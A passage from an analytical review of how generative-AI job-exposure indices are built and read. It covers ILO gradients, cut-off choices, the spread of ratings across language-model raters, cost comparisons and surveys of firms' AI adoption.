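On the 2023 scores, the count rises from 5.5 million workers (about 4%) to 74.1 million (about 57%), even though the ratings stay the same. The employment figures are from May 2021, so none of these totals describes the 2026 workforce, but the rows can still be compared.

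The largest proportional jump is between quarter and half credit, because with half credit a job made up entirely of integration-dependent tasks scores exactly 0.5, and any directly exposed work raises it above the cut-off. With quarter credit the same job scores 0.25, and a third of its time would have to go to directly exposed tasks for it to reach 0.5. With the usual δ and cut-off, many occupations therefore happen to score close to 0.5.

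The adjusted index is less sensitive to δ because fewer of its tasks are in the middle group. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks there in 2023, while the seven models that rated tasks for Mouchel and colleagues put between 12% and 24% there. As a result, the adjusted index gives more exposed workers than the 2023 scores at quarter credit or less, and fewer at half credit or more. Whether the newer measurement shows more or less exposure therefore depends on δ. The two measures rank occupations in nearly the same order at half credit, with a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation is only 0.54 at zero credit.

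Mouchel and colleagues conclude, mostly persuasively, that no data can settle the right value of δ. Data can show whether someone has built the software since 2023, but if so, the task belongs in the directly exposed group, where δ doesn't apply. For software that doesn't exist yet, the right value depends on the purpose of the count. A union that wants to know whose work could change this year has reason to set δ near 0, while a ministry planning school curricula for the 2030s has reason to set it near 1. The 2023 data include the scores at both extremes, so anyone who quotes a single total could easily give the range too.

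The total also depends on what information the raters receive. The unadjusted index put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 when the seven models rated tasks without the news passages and other added context, and 39.0 million when the models had that material. In the adjusted index, adding the context moved 136 occupations, with 19.8 million workers in total, from above 0.5 to below it and moved none the other way.

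A headcount also determines who appears to need help. On the 2023 scores, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 34.2% of the highest-paid fifth. On the adjusted index, the shares are 0.5% and 38.4%. A retraining scheme that used this cut-off for eligibility would exclude almost all of the lowest-paid workers under the adjusted index. Mouchel and colleagues warn that part of this shift reflects who uses Claude, and they recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do.

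### The ILO's "one in four"

The ILO's headline figure includes every occupation in Gradients 1 to 4, rather than applying a single cut-off. The gradients depend on the spread of task scores as well as their average, so at the lower end an occupation can count as exposed while another with a higher average does not. Car, taxi and van drivers have an average score of only 0.28, but they count as exposed because their task scores vary so much that the average plus the standard deviation comes to 0.51, just over the limit of 0.5. Telecommunications engineering technicians average 0.45, but their task scores are so similar that the sum is 0.49, so they don't count.

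Many readers of "one in four jobs" probably picture office workers, but the total includes every taxi driver and shop assistant.

Gmyrek and colleagues classified 112 occupations as exposed and estimated that they account for about 24% of world employment. Only 13 of these occupations are in Gradient 4, the highest, and they account for 3.3% of world employment. They include bookkeeping clerks, whose tasks average 0.64. Gradient 4 includes 4.7% of employed women but only 2.4% of employed men, mainly because women hold more of the clerical jobs. The share of all workers in any of the four gradients ranges from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in high-income countries.

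The ILO's 2023 index put 2.3% of world employment in its highest category, and the later edition put 3.3% there. The two percentages can't serve as a time series or show AI's progress, because the researchers changed both the scores and the categories between editions. They lowered the scores for clerical tasks such as taking meeting notes, after two years of experience showed how much human effort these still needed, and raised the scores for some highly digital jobs. The average score across occupations fell slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. The new categories also dropped a large group called "the big unknown", which had held 16.2% of employment in the 2023 edition.

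Gmyrek and colleagues describe their estimates as an "upper threshold" for the share of employment that AI could affect if employers everywhere fully adopted it, and say that the figures measure exposure, not actual impact. This caution helps keep readers from treating 24% as a forecast, but the estimates aren't strictly an upper limit. Gmyrek and colleagues say the estimates reflect the technology at the start of 2025 and leave out later advances. The estimates also leave out competition from displaced workers.

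At the launch, the ILO offered the reassurance that exposed jobs would mostly change. In the paper, Gmyrek and colleagues share that expectation, because nearly all jobs include tasks that need a person. But they add that employers may need fewer people for the remaining work, so even partial automation could reduce employment in the higher gradients. UN News (2025) also reported a warning that lower exposure doesn't mean lower risk, because even a little automation could do serious harm where labour protections are weak or few people have digital access.

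### Carrying the scores to other countries

All these totals require scores that fit each country's employment statistics, but most exposure scores are for American occupations. The usual solution is a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes in one classification to those in another. The conversion often takes several crosswalks. In one of its checks, *The Jagged Global Economy* converts O\*NET's detailed codes to the 2018 US classification, then to the 2010 version, then to ISCO's detailed occupations, and finally to ISCO's broader two-digit groups. It then weights the groups by the number of people employed in them in each country.

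Each match can lose detail. One two-digit group includes finance managers, human resource managers, and sales and marketing managers. Of these three, only sales and marketing managers count as exposed on the ILO's index, in Gradient 2. The other two have minimal exposure. If a country publishes only the two-digit total, researchers can't separate them. Some occupations have no clear match. Lund and colleagues cite a study of AI chatbots in Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who could only use occupations that corresponded cleanly in the two systems. O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who do much of the labour behind AI systems, often in poorer countries.

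*The Jagged Global Economy* finds that countries largely keep their rankings when researchers swap one exposure index for another. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on the choice of index, but it doesn't show that a job involves the same work everywhere, because a mistaken assumption about job content could affect every index in the same way. A crosswalk gives an IT developer the same score in India and the United States, though Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the role might differ substantially between the two countries.

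One way around the problem is to ask people what they do at work, as two international surveys do. The OECD runs PIAAC, mainly in richer countries, and the World Bank runs STEP in cities in poorer ones. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Carbonero and colleagues used language software in 2023 to measure how similar the survey descriptions were to O\*NET's tasks, then transferred the tasks' exposure scores to those descriptions. But the two surveys together cover only 53 countries, and the STEP answers date from the early 2010s. In 2025, Lewandowski and colleagues used regression to estimate how the content of occupations varies with a country's characteristics. They applied the result to countries without a survey, which raised the total to 103, but the descriptions of work in the added countries are predictions.

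The ILO's index needs no crosswalk from O\*NET because it scores ISCO's own tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it removes one source of error. But the index uses the same task list for each occupation in every country, and its scores started from a survey of workers in Poland.

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a later study from the ILO and the World Bank, tested that assumption by using PIAAC and STEP data to compare the content of jobs in 46 countries. The study found that workers in poorer countries use computers less and do fewer "non-routine analytical" tasks, such as reading reports or solving difficult problems, even in highly exposed occupations. They do more routine physical work. A bookkeeper who keeps a paper ledger has the same ISCO code as one who uses accounting software, but generative AI can do much less for the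 one with the ledger.

The three researchers then estimated how exposure scores relate to four features of work: computer use, routine manual tasks, analytical tasks and dealing with people. They used that relationship to predict a new score for each occupation in each country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They concluded that standard measures probably overstate exposure in poorer countries.

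The direction of this result is believable, but the evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests. In the 15 STEP countries, many people hadn't answered the questions about their tasks, and an average of 38% of the answers about reading were missing. The researchers therefore inferred the content of jobs there from answers about computer use, using a relationship estimated in the PIAAC countries. For the poorest countries in the sample, then, "fewer analytical tasks" largely means "less computer use". An earlier study gives some support for this method. It found that scores inferred this way correlate strongly with the answers STEP did collect. The researchers did not sort occupations into new gradients, so there is no corrected figure to compare with the ILO's 24%.

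The employment data can be uncertain too. In the same study, the researchers applied the ILO's unadjusted index to 135 countries that have two-thirds of the world's workers. Where a country's statistics lacked detailed occupations, they used average scores from a country that resembled it in income, population, region, internet use and broad mix of jobs. They found about 15% of employment exposed in low-income countries, where the ILO's 2025 paper found 11%, and about 32% in high-income countries, where it found 34%. Both studies used the same index scores, so the differences come from which countries the researchers included and how they filled the gaps.

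### Viet Nam and South-East Asia

In April 2026, the ILO counted 11.5 million exposed workers in Viet Nam, or 20.8% of employment there. Việt Nam News reported the accompanying caution as a forecast that most of these workers would likely see their tasks reshaped rather than replaced. Thu Hằng (2026), in *11.5 million Vietnamese laborers facing pressure from GenAI*, likewise reported that the most probable scenario was a change in tasks, not mass displacement. Exposure scores can't support this forecast on their own, nor can they support the similar one about the global index.

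The smaller Vietnamese figure is also easy to misread. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI reshapes work patterns in Viet Nam*, the risk of "full automation" affects less than 2% of the workforce. That is probably the share of workers in Gradient 4, but an occupation can enter Gradient 4 with an average task score of 0.6, where 1 would be full automation. Even data entry clerk, the most exposed occupation, averages only 0.70.

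The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN*, published in July 2026, puts 22.9% of employment in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, or nearly 80 million workers, in Gradients 1 to 4. The top gradient has 11.7 million workers, or 3.3% of employment, the same share as worldwide. About three-quarters of the exposed workers are in the two lowest gradients. Another 67% of all workers are in occupations with no identified exposure, and the rest have minimal exposure, which the 22.9% does not include.

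National shares range widely. Singapore has the highest, at 42.2%, followed by the Philippines at 28.1%, with Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand all between 20% and 22%. Five months earlier, BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) had reported from another ILO brief that the Philippines had the region's highest share of jobs at risk, at 27.2%. The ranking probably changed because the earlier comparison left out Singapore, whose figure in the July report comes from *Disruption without Dividend?*. The national figures also rest on surveys from different years, such as 2017 for Laos and 2024 for Viet Nam.

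The July report doesn't correct for gaps in digital infrastructure, as the ILO acknowledges in a note, or for differences in what people do under the same job title. If the findings in *Disruption without Dividend?* are right, the estimate of 80 million probably overstates what AI could do now in the region's poorer countries.

Unlike the global index paper, the regional report also compares exposure with employment. The number of workers in exposed occupations grew from about 66 million in 2017 to 74 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and to 80 million in 2025. The ILO found no evidence so far of large-scale job losses associated with generative AI, although growth in the top gradient slowed after 2022 and employment was weaker among young workers in some highly exposed jobs. The ILO warns that these trends can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment, because the exposed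 occupations were already expanding as the region's service industries grew. A rising count of exposed workers isn't necessarily bad news either. The ILO used the same scores for every year, so the extra 14 million since 2017 reflect job growth in these occupations, not an advance in AI.

In the report, the ILO cautions that exposure "should not be interpreted as a measure of labour market impact". This is firmer than the wording for Viet Nam, because it does not predict whether jobs will change or disappear. The press release, headlined *AI may affect nearly 80 million workers in the ASEAN region*, was looser and described generative AI as "set to touch the working lives" of all those people. For that to happen, the workers or their employers would have to start using it. In Singapore, the most exposed country in the report, 71.5% of firms in an early 2026 government survey had not begun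 to adopt AI.

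## How far the measures disagree and how they age

Merola and her co-authors checked how far seven exposure measures agree by correlating each one with occupations' wages. They put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the seven into a combined score. The ILO brief takes the results from the longer review. A positive correlation means that better-paid occupations tend to have higher exposure scores.

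| Exposure measure | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2017) | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) | −0.07 |
| Septiandri and colleagues (2024) | 0.18 |
| Webb (2020) | 0.27 |
| The ILO's first index (2023) | 0.28 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.54 |
| Average of the seven | 0.30 |

The brief's table dates the Felten measure to 2018, but the accompanying text gives 2021 for the same result. The brief's list of the measures it compares also gives 2021, so that date is probably right.

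According to the brief, the table shows a sharp divergence between older and newer measures. Most of that divergence comes from Frey and Osborne's measure alone. The brief groups the 2018 scores with Frey and Osborne's as pointing to low-wage work, even though the correlation between the two is close to zero (−0.07). The brief is also unclear about where Webb's measure belongs. It counts the measure among those designed around AI in the passage on wages, but in the next passage lists it with early approaches that point to engineering and low-skilled manual jobs.

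Frey and Osborne's scores fall as pay rises because their experts expected the need for creative and social intelligence to hold automation back. Managers, scientists and lawyers need a lot of both, so these occupations scored low, while routine clerical and manual jobs scored high. The Felten and Eloundou measures reflect AI's progress in language and analysis. People in well-paid jobs spend more of the day reading, writing and analysing, so these scores rise with pay.

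Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Nine Raters, One Index*. They built an index of British jobs' exposure to generative AI and correlated it with Webb's three patent scores. Webb used the same method for all three, so the main difference between them is the technology. The correlation was −0.47 for robots, about zero for software and 0.31 for AI. The index's correlation with Frey and Osborne's scores was −0.58. Old and new measures therefore disagree largely because they measure different technologies. Averaging them doesn't cancel out errors as averaging repeated measurements of one thing would. The ILO acknowledges in a footnote to the brief that putting the measures on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent.

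Patents give an unusual ranking, even among measures of AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, a 2026 statistics paper, combines several sources into one corrected score and reports a correlation of 0.96 between that score and the ratings by GPT-4 and ChatGPT-5, but only 0.07 for Webb's patent-based measure. The 0.96 is high partly because the combined score includes ratings by language models.

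### Changing only the rater

The measures in the ILO's table differ in technology, method and instructions all at once. A cleaner test keeps the tasks and instructions the same and changes only the language model rating them. The ILO brief notes that very few studies have done this.

Henseke and colleagues used nine models to rate exposure, five from OpenAI, three from Google and one from the Chinese company Zhipu. Each model rated 44 general work activities in each of 25 occupational groups, or 1,100 combinations in all. The instructions resembled the 2023 rubric, but AI had to save only 25% of the time a task takes, instead of half. A model could divide its answer among the four classes, for instance a 60% chance of direct exposure and a 40% chance of none. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important each activity was to 5,784 workers in a British survey, which gave every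 worker's job a score.

The models' rankings were largely similar, but their exposure scores differed widely. For any two models, the rank correlation across the 1,100 combinations was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

Both results can hold because many scores lie just below the cut-off. The average job scored 0.29 with the strictest model and 0.46 with the most generous. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Raising the average from 0.30 to 0.46 would then increase the share of jobs above 0.5 from about 2% to about 34%, even if both models ranked the jobs identically. Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from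 29% to 4%, but the order of the tasks changed little.

The broad outline of the ranking was more stable than the positions of individual occupations. Managers, professionals and technicians were on average at the 69th percentile of exposure, while machine operatives and workers in elementary jobs, such as labouring, were at the 14th. Media professionals ranked third of 78 occupations on average, but their position ranged from first to fifteenth depending on the model.

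Replacing a model with a newer version can change the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. Henseke and colleagues varied one thing at a time and measured how consistently the 1,100 combinations kept their order, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.89 or 0.96 when they ran the same model again and 0.85 when they made small changes to the wording. It fell to 0.75 across successive versions of Google's model, about the same as across models from three different companies.

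### A less reassuring replication

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, re-ran the 2023 rubric on GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models rating the same tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives the underlying averages, which range from 0.14 to 0.51, and reports that the models agreed on 57% to 73% of task labels. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%.

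Accounts of the study for general readers describe its main figure differently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that AI could affect between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin presents the same range as the share of *occupations* with high direct exposure. Northwestern's version fits the working paper, which describes a spread in average exposure. Northwestern gives a separate range of 3% to 51% for occupations at "high risk".

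Yin also told Northwestern that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", which conflicts with what Henseke and colleagues found. The article gives no correlation, so it's hard to judge how large the conflict is, but the choice of rubric may explain part of it. The 2023 rubric forces each task into one class, so a small difference in judgement can move a task's score from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 1. When Henseke and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 2023 rubric, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with the one it had produced under their own instructions. That is lower than the correlation between any two of their nine raters, though many tied scores helped lower it.

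Other studies also find both agreement and disagreement between models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models score tasks on eight features, and the resulting occupation rankings correlated at about 0.97 with the main model's. Some of that agreement came from a rule that the models first had to give every physical task a zero. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), which uses language models to score cognitive aspects of work, two Claude models ranked 114 tasks similarly, with a correlation of 0.75. Their correlations with a small OpenAI model were only 0.43 and 0.27.

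Different models' scores probably consistently rank desk work as more exposed than manual work, but are much less consistent in how they rank desk jobs against each other. Northwestern's examples of disagreement are accountants, advertising managers and chief executives. A ministry can rely on the scores to show that office clerks are more exposed than roofers. It should be more careful about ranking accountants above advertising managers, and it has little basis for announcing what percentage of jobs is highly exposed.

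Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they could all be wrong in the same way. Henseke and colleagues set this out in an equation for the rating that model $r$ gives to a combination $c$ of task and occupation:

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

$G_c^*$ is the true exposure, $b_c$ is an error common to all the models, $\delta_c(r)$ is a systematic tendency of one model or company, and $u_c(r)$ is anything else specific to that rating. Averaging over many models shrinks the last two terms but does not reduce $b_c$. A common error is plausible because all the models have probably learned from some of the same articles about which jobs AI will affect. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, has the same problem. Its researchers tested fourteen models against the models' own consensus, and they acknowledge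 that a good result shows closeness to the other models rather than to human judgement.

Some outside evidence suggests that the ranking is informative. Among the most exposed fifth of British workers, the estimated share using AI software at work rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth, it stayed below 10%. This supports the ILO's proposal to treat exposure as an early warning, at least of where people will start to use AI.

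### Pay and job adverts

The choice of rater matters most when researchers use exposure scores to explain what has happened to jobs. Henseke and colleagues ran two such analyses nine times each, once with each model's ratings. They used each occupation's rank instead of its score, which removed the models' disagreement about levels.

The choice of model hardly affected the results for pay. The data covered 279,709 employees between 2017 and early 2026. More exposed occupations pay better on average, but for occupations half the ranking apart, that advantage was about 2% smaller from 2023 onwards than in 2022. The estimate was between 1.8% and 2.2% for all nine models. The advantage had already shrunk between 2017 and 2022, before most people had heard of generative AI, so the researchers don't attribute the later decline to it.

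The result for job adverts was less stable. Henseke and colleagues counted new online adverts by occupation, local area and quarter, and compared more and less exposed occupations within the same broad occupational group and region. From 2023 to mid-2025, there were about 8% fewer new adverts for every 30 percentile points of exposure, relative to the quarter before ChatGPT's release. The result was negative and statistically significant with all nine models, which on its own would have made it look very secure.

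As with pay, the trend had started before ChatGPT appeared. More exposed occupations had relatively more adverts in 2017–19 than just before its release, and most of that difference had gone by the third quarter of 2020. Remote work was a possible cause, since the pandemic had changed how many people worked from home, and jobs that people can do from home tend to be the ones AI can help with. The researchers measured an occupation's teleworkability by the share of its full-time staff who mainly worked from home in 2021–22, and found that it had a correlation of 0.82 with exposure.

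They then let adverts for teleworkable occupations follow their own path over time, to keep changes linked to remote work out of the exposure estimate. Before this step, the more exposed of two occupations half the ranking apart had about 13% fewer new adverts after 2022. Afterwards, the average estimate was about 10% *more* adverts for the more exposed occupation, though it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Seven of the nine models gave statistically significant increases, the largest about 18%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave decreases of around 1%.

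To combine the nine estimates, Henseke and colleagues used a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

$$T = \bar{W} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$T$ is the total variance, a measure of uncertainty. $\bar{W}$ is the average sampling variance of the models' estimates, $B$ is the variance between those estimates, and $m$ is the number of models. In the advert analysis with teleworkability, $\bar{W}$ was about 0.0001 and the second term about 0.0047. Disagreement between models therefore made up 98% of the uncertainty, compared with about 5% in the pay analysis. The formula covers only these nine models, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

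Depending on the model, the same data could have supported a paper reporting that exposed occupations gained adverts or one reporting no relationship. Once the analysis removes what exposure shares with teleworkability, much of what remains is the part of the ranking on which the models disagree. A researcher using a single model would have had no sign of this problem, and with more than a million observations, the margin of error would have been very small.

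Yin and colleagues found a similar reversal in US county employment data. The estimated relationship between exposure and employment ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on the rater. Yin's IZA article describes the positive result as predicting employment gains, but in the working paper it is statistically insignificant. The sounder conclusion is that the negative finding disappears with some raters. Yin recommends that researchers report the range of results from several models. Doing so would at least have exposed the problem in both studies.

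### Model judges compared with workers

Comparing models with one another can't show which of them is right. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared models with workers instead. The models judged work that AI had already produced, which is related to rating exposure but different, because an exposure rater has to imagine what AI could do. The workers' judgments came from a survey in which people with experience of an occupation scored AI's responses to tasks from it on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits.

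Suppose a paralegal scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a model scores the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but if a summary needs at least a 7 to be usable, three pass on the paralegal's scores and none pass on the model's.

Lyu and Thompson found this kind of disagreement throughout their data. They tested 33 judges, each combining a model with a way of instructing or training it, on 4,501 worker ratings. When a worker had scored two responses to the same task differently, every judge matched the worker's preference more often than chance. The best judge matched it 66% of the time, though a simple program that looked only at the words in each response managed 64%. The workers considered 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly every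 response the same score.

The difference also appears when responses are grouped by occupation. Workers accepted most of the sampled responses in 69% of the 307 occupations with enough data, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only one occupation. How well a judge ranked responses did not indicate how closely its average scores for occupations would match the workers' averages, but those worker averages were very unreliable because each response had only one rating.

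Because of that single rating, Lyu and Thompson also can't say who was right when a judge and a worker disagreed. A strict model may have detected errors that the worker missed. Adjusting the judges' scores to match a sample of worker ratings brought the overall acceptance rate into line, but so did a constant that didn't use their scores at all. These results don't directly measure the error in exposure scores, but they make it harder to trust an exposure level that a model has set without a human reference, since models differed from workers by this much even when judging finished work.

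### Why the 2023 scores are out of date

Lund and colleagues say the scores from the 2023 rubric measure what was technically feasible for a language model "circa early 2023". AI in late 2026 can do far more, including planning, browsing the web and working through long series of steps. Yet *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 paper that compares AI exposure with working conditions, still uses the ratings GPT-4 produced in 2023 as its main exposure measure.

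Old scores are still useful in research because they make studies comparable and because changes in employment after 2023 can't have influenced them. They are much less suitable for describing what AI can do today. They also limit newer measures that incorporate them, such as Anthropic's measure of actual use. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), about 44% of tasks automatically score zero on that measure because of their 2023 ratings.

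The ILO brief lists easy updating as an advantage of ratings by generative AI and doesn't include ageing among its five limits. But when a newer model produces different ratings, it is hard to know what the change means. The 2023 rubric describes the same limited technology whichever model applies it, so a rater that followed it exactly would have no reason to raise a score in 2026. The jump for economists from 10% with GPT-4 to just over 50% with GPT-5 therefore can't be used to measure AI's progress. Northwestern University quotes Yin and her co-authors as saying that re-running an old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores.

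Newer models don't consistently give higher ratings. In the tests by Henseke and colleagues, the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.29 over three generations of Google's model. With OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. These averages are not a reliable record of technical progress, since they would suggest that AI had become less capable or had not improved.

Newer models may also have been trained on text about how people use AI. If a model rates a task as exposed because its training data shows that people already use chatbots for it, the score partly measures adoption. Henseke and colleagues tested for this by checking whether later models raised their ratings most for the tasks that people often bring to Claude. They found a clear sign in one of six comparisons, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model might equally have assessed those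 tasks more accurately, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

Rankings can also age, because the next advances in AI may not affect the same occupations as the last ones. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to anticipate this by rating how easily AI companies could train a system to do each task through reinforcement learning, in which the system practises and is rewarded for success. Tasks scored well if a computer could simulate the setting and check the result. Power plant operators and railway conductors ranked high on this index but low on existing measures of AI exposure, while musicians and chief executives showed the reverse. Data entry and payroll clerks also ranked near the top. The index had no clear relationship with pay once the researchers allowed for seniority. If they are right about where AI will improve, today's link between exposure and high wages could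 weaken, just as the earlier link with low wages did.

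## What lies between a task AI can do and a lost job

Even if every rater were right about what AI can do, the scores wouldn't show how many people will lose work. That also depends on whether firms find AI cheaper than workers, start using it and fit it into the rest of their production, and on how customers respond to any change in price. People who lose jobs also look for new ones, which spreads the effect to occupations with low scores. Some of these steps reduce job losses and others increase them. The ILO brief mentions them all, most in a sentence or two.

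### Whether AI is cheaper than the worker

In the economic model that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe in their review, a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. One way to write the comparison is that AI pays if

$$F + w\,h_1 < w\,h_0$$

Here $w$ is the worker's hourly cost, $h_0$ is the number of hours the task takes each year without AI, $h_1$ is the number of hours of human checking it needs with AI, and $F$ is the yearly cost of the software, including connecting it to the firm's systems.

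A task's exposure score doesn't change with a firm's wages or how much of the task it has to do, but both affect whether software would save the firm money. In a hypothetical example, a clerk spends 400 hours a year reconciling bank records at 30 dollars an hour, which costs 12,000 dollars. Software that costs 5,000 dollars a year and needs 100 hours of checking reduces the total to 8,000. In a country where the same clerk costs 8 dollars an hour, the work costs 3,200 dollars without the software and 5,800 with it, so the firm would lose money. A firm that pays 30 dollars an hour but has only 100 hours of reconciliation a year would probably lose money too, because the software costs more than the 3,000 dollars it now pays the clerk.

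The ILO brief makes this point in general terms and cites an early study, *Beyond AI exposure* by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), which examined which tasks are cost-effective to automate with computer vision (software that interprets images). The brief concludes from the study that cost will probably have a large influence on how far AI spreads. That conclusion may not fully apply to language models. Many firms can rent the same model and use it for many tasks, which should lower $F$, but each firm still has to connect the model to its own records and pay someone to check the results.

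The comparison also changes over time. If the price of AI falls, more tasks become worth automating, even if AI's abilities, and therefore the exposure scores, stay the same.

Automating a task that is barely worth automating can hurt workers. In the first example, the firm saves 4,000 dollars, but the clerk loses 300 hours of work worth 9,000 dollars. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a warning from Daron Acemoglu and other economists about "so-so automation", in which machines replace people without being much better than them. The small saving leaves the firm little room to cut prices or expand, so few new jobs make up for the lost hours.

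### How many firms and workers use AI

Published AI adoption rates for 2026 range from about a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten. The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, cited in Benaich (2026), *AI adoption in 2026*. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of charts from the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the bureau's figure for early autumn. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments data from Ramp, which handles business spending. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives for *Firm Data on AI*.

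| Businesses covered | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses in general, September–October 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's data, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product or service that month | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, published February 2026 | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
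| Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | Respondent reports regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The estimates probably differ mainly because each source covers different businesses. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over a billion dollars in revenue, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. The Census figure is the best guide to businesses in general, but most businesses are small, so it is less informative about where people work. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

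*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms were larger than average, accounting for 32% of employment. A firm counts as a user if a single department uses AI, so the 32% is not the share of workers who used it. The paper also reports that 57% of the adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions.

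Workers may also use AI when their employer doesn't report it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that almost 40% of Americans were using generative AI for some purpose, while fewer than one firm in ten told the Census Bureau it used AI to produce goods or services. Even people who use AI can use it very little. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. With use that low, it isn't surprising that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment so far, or that 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau the same in a survey that Tabarrok (2026) summarises in *AI and Employment*.

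Firms' use of AI is rising quickly, but changes in the survey question make the trend easy to misread. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to between 17% and 18% without a matching jump in use. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Figures since 19 October may not be comparable, because the Bureau now asks firms about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The change followed an executive order on terminology.

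Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later, slightly below the rate in early October. Exposure scores don't include firms' plans, so asking firms is a better way to forecast adoption over the next six months.

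Ekkehard Ernst, a co-author of the brief, told the news outlet Yicai that new technologies typically take a long time to affect employment and that firms will adapt to AI gradually (Chen, *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says*, 2025). He points out that forecasters 10 to 15 years ago predicted AI would affect 40% to 50% of jobs, and that no such drastic change has appeared. Executives spend few hours using AI, which fits his view. But his argument relies on earlier technologies, and a slow effect can still be large. Ernst also says that AI is reshaping jobs more than replacing them on a massive scale. That may be correct for the labour market of December 2025 and still not be a safe forecast for 2030.

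#### Internet access in poorer countries

In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues compare exposure with internet access. They treat jobs in the ILO's highest-exposure group as the most open to automation, and jobs in the lower exposed groups as leaning more towards augmentation. Even in low-income countries, most workers in the automatable jobs are online, because these are mainly office jobs, but many of the workers AI could help lack adequate internet access. The researchers' earlier study of Latin America and the Caribbean found this problem in nearly half the jobs that could benefit from AI. They conclude that poorer countries may experience the disruption before the productivity gains.

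The clerical jobs at risk are few, but they make up a disproportionate share of the good skilled jobs in these economies. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many women a way into employment. If AI takes over this work before it has grown, the jobs may never be created, and the loss would be easy to miss because no one would be dismissed.

But internet access only makes displacement possible. Firms have less reason to replace a low-paid clerk, like the one in the example who costs 8 dollars an hour. The prediction that disruption will come first therefore depends on AI becoming cheap enough to compete with low-paid office workers, and data on internet access can't show whether it will.

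### How firms reorganise work

A firm that buys AI may save a lot of time without cutting a job. If each clerk saves eight hours a week, a firm with one clerk still needs that clerk, though perhaps for fewer hours. A firm with five clerks saves 40 hours, the equivalent of a full-time job, but it can cut a job only if it can divide the remaining work among the other four clerks.

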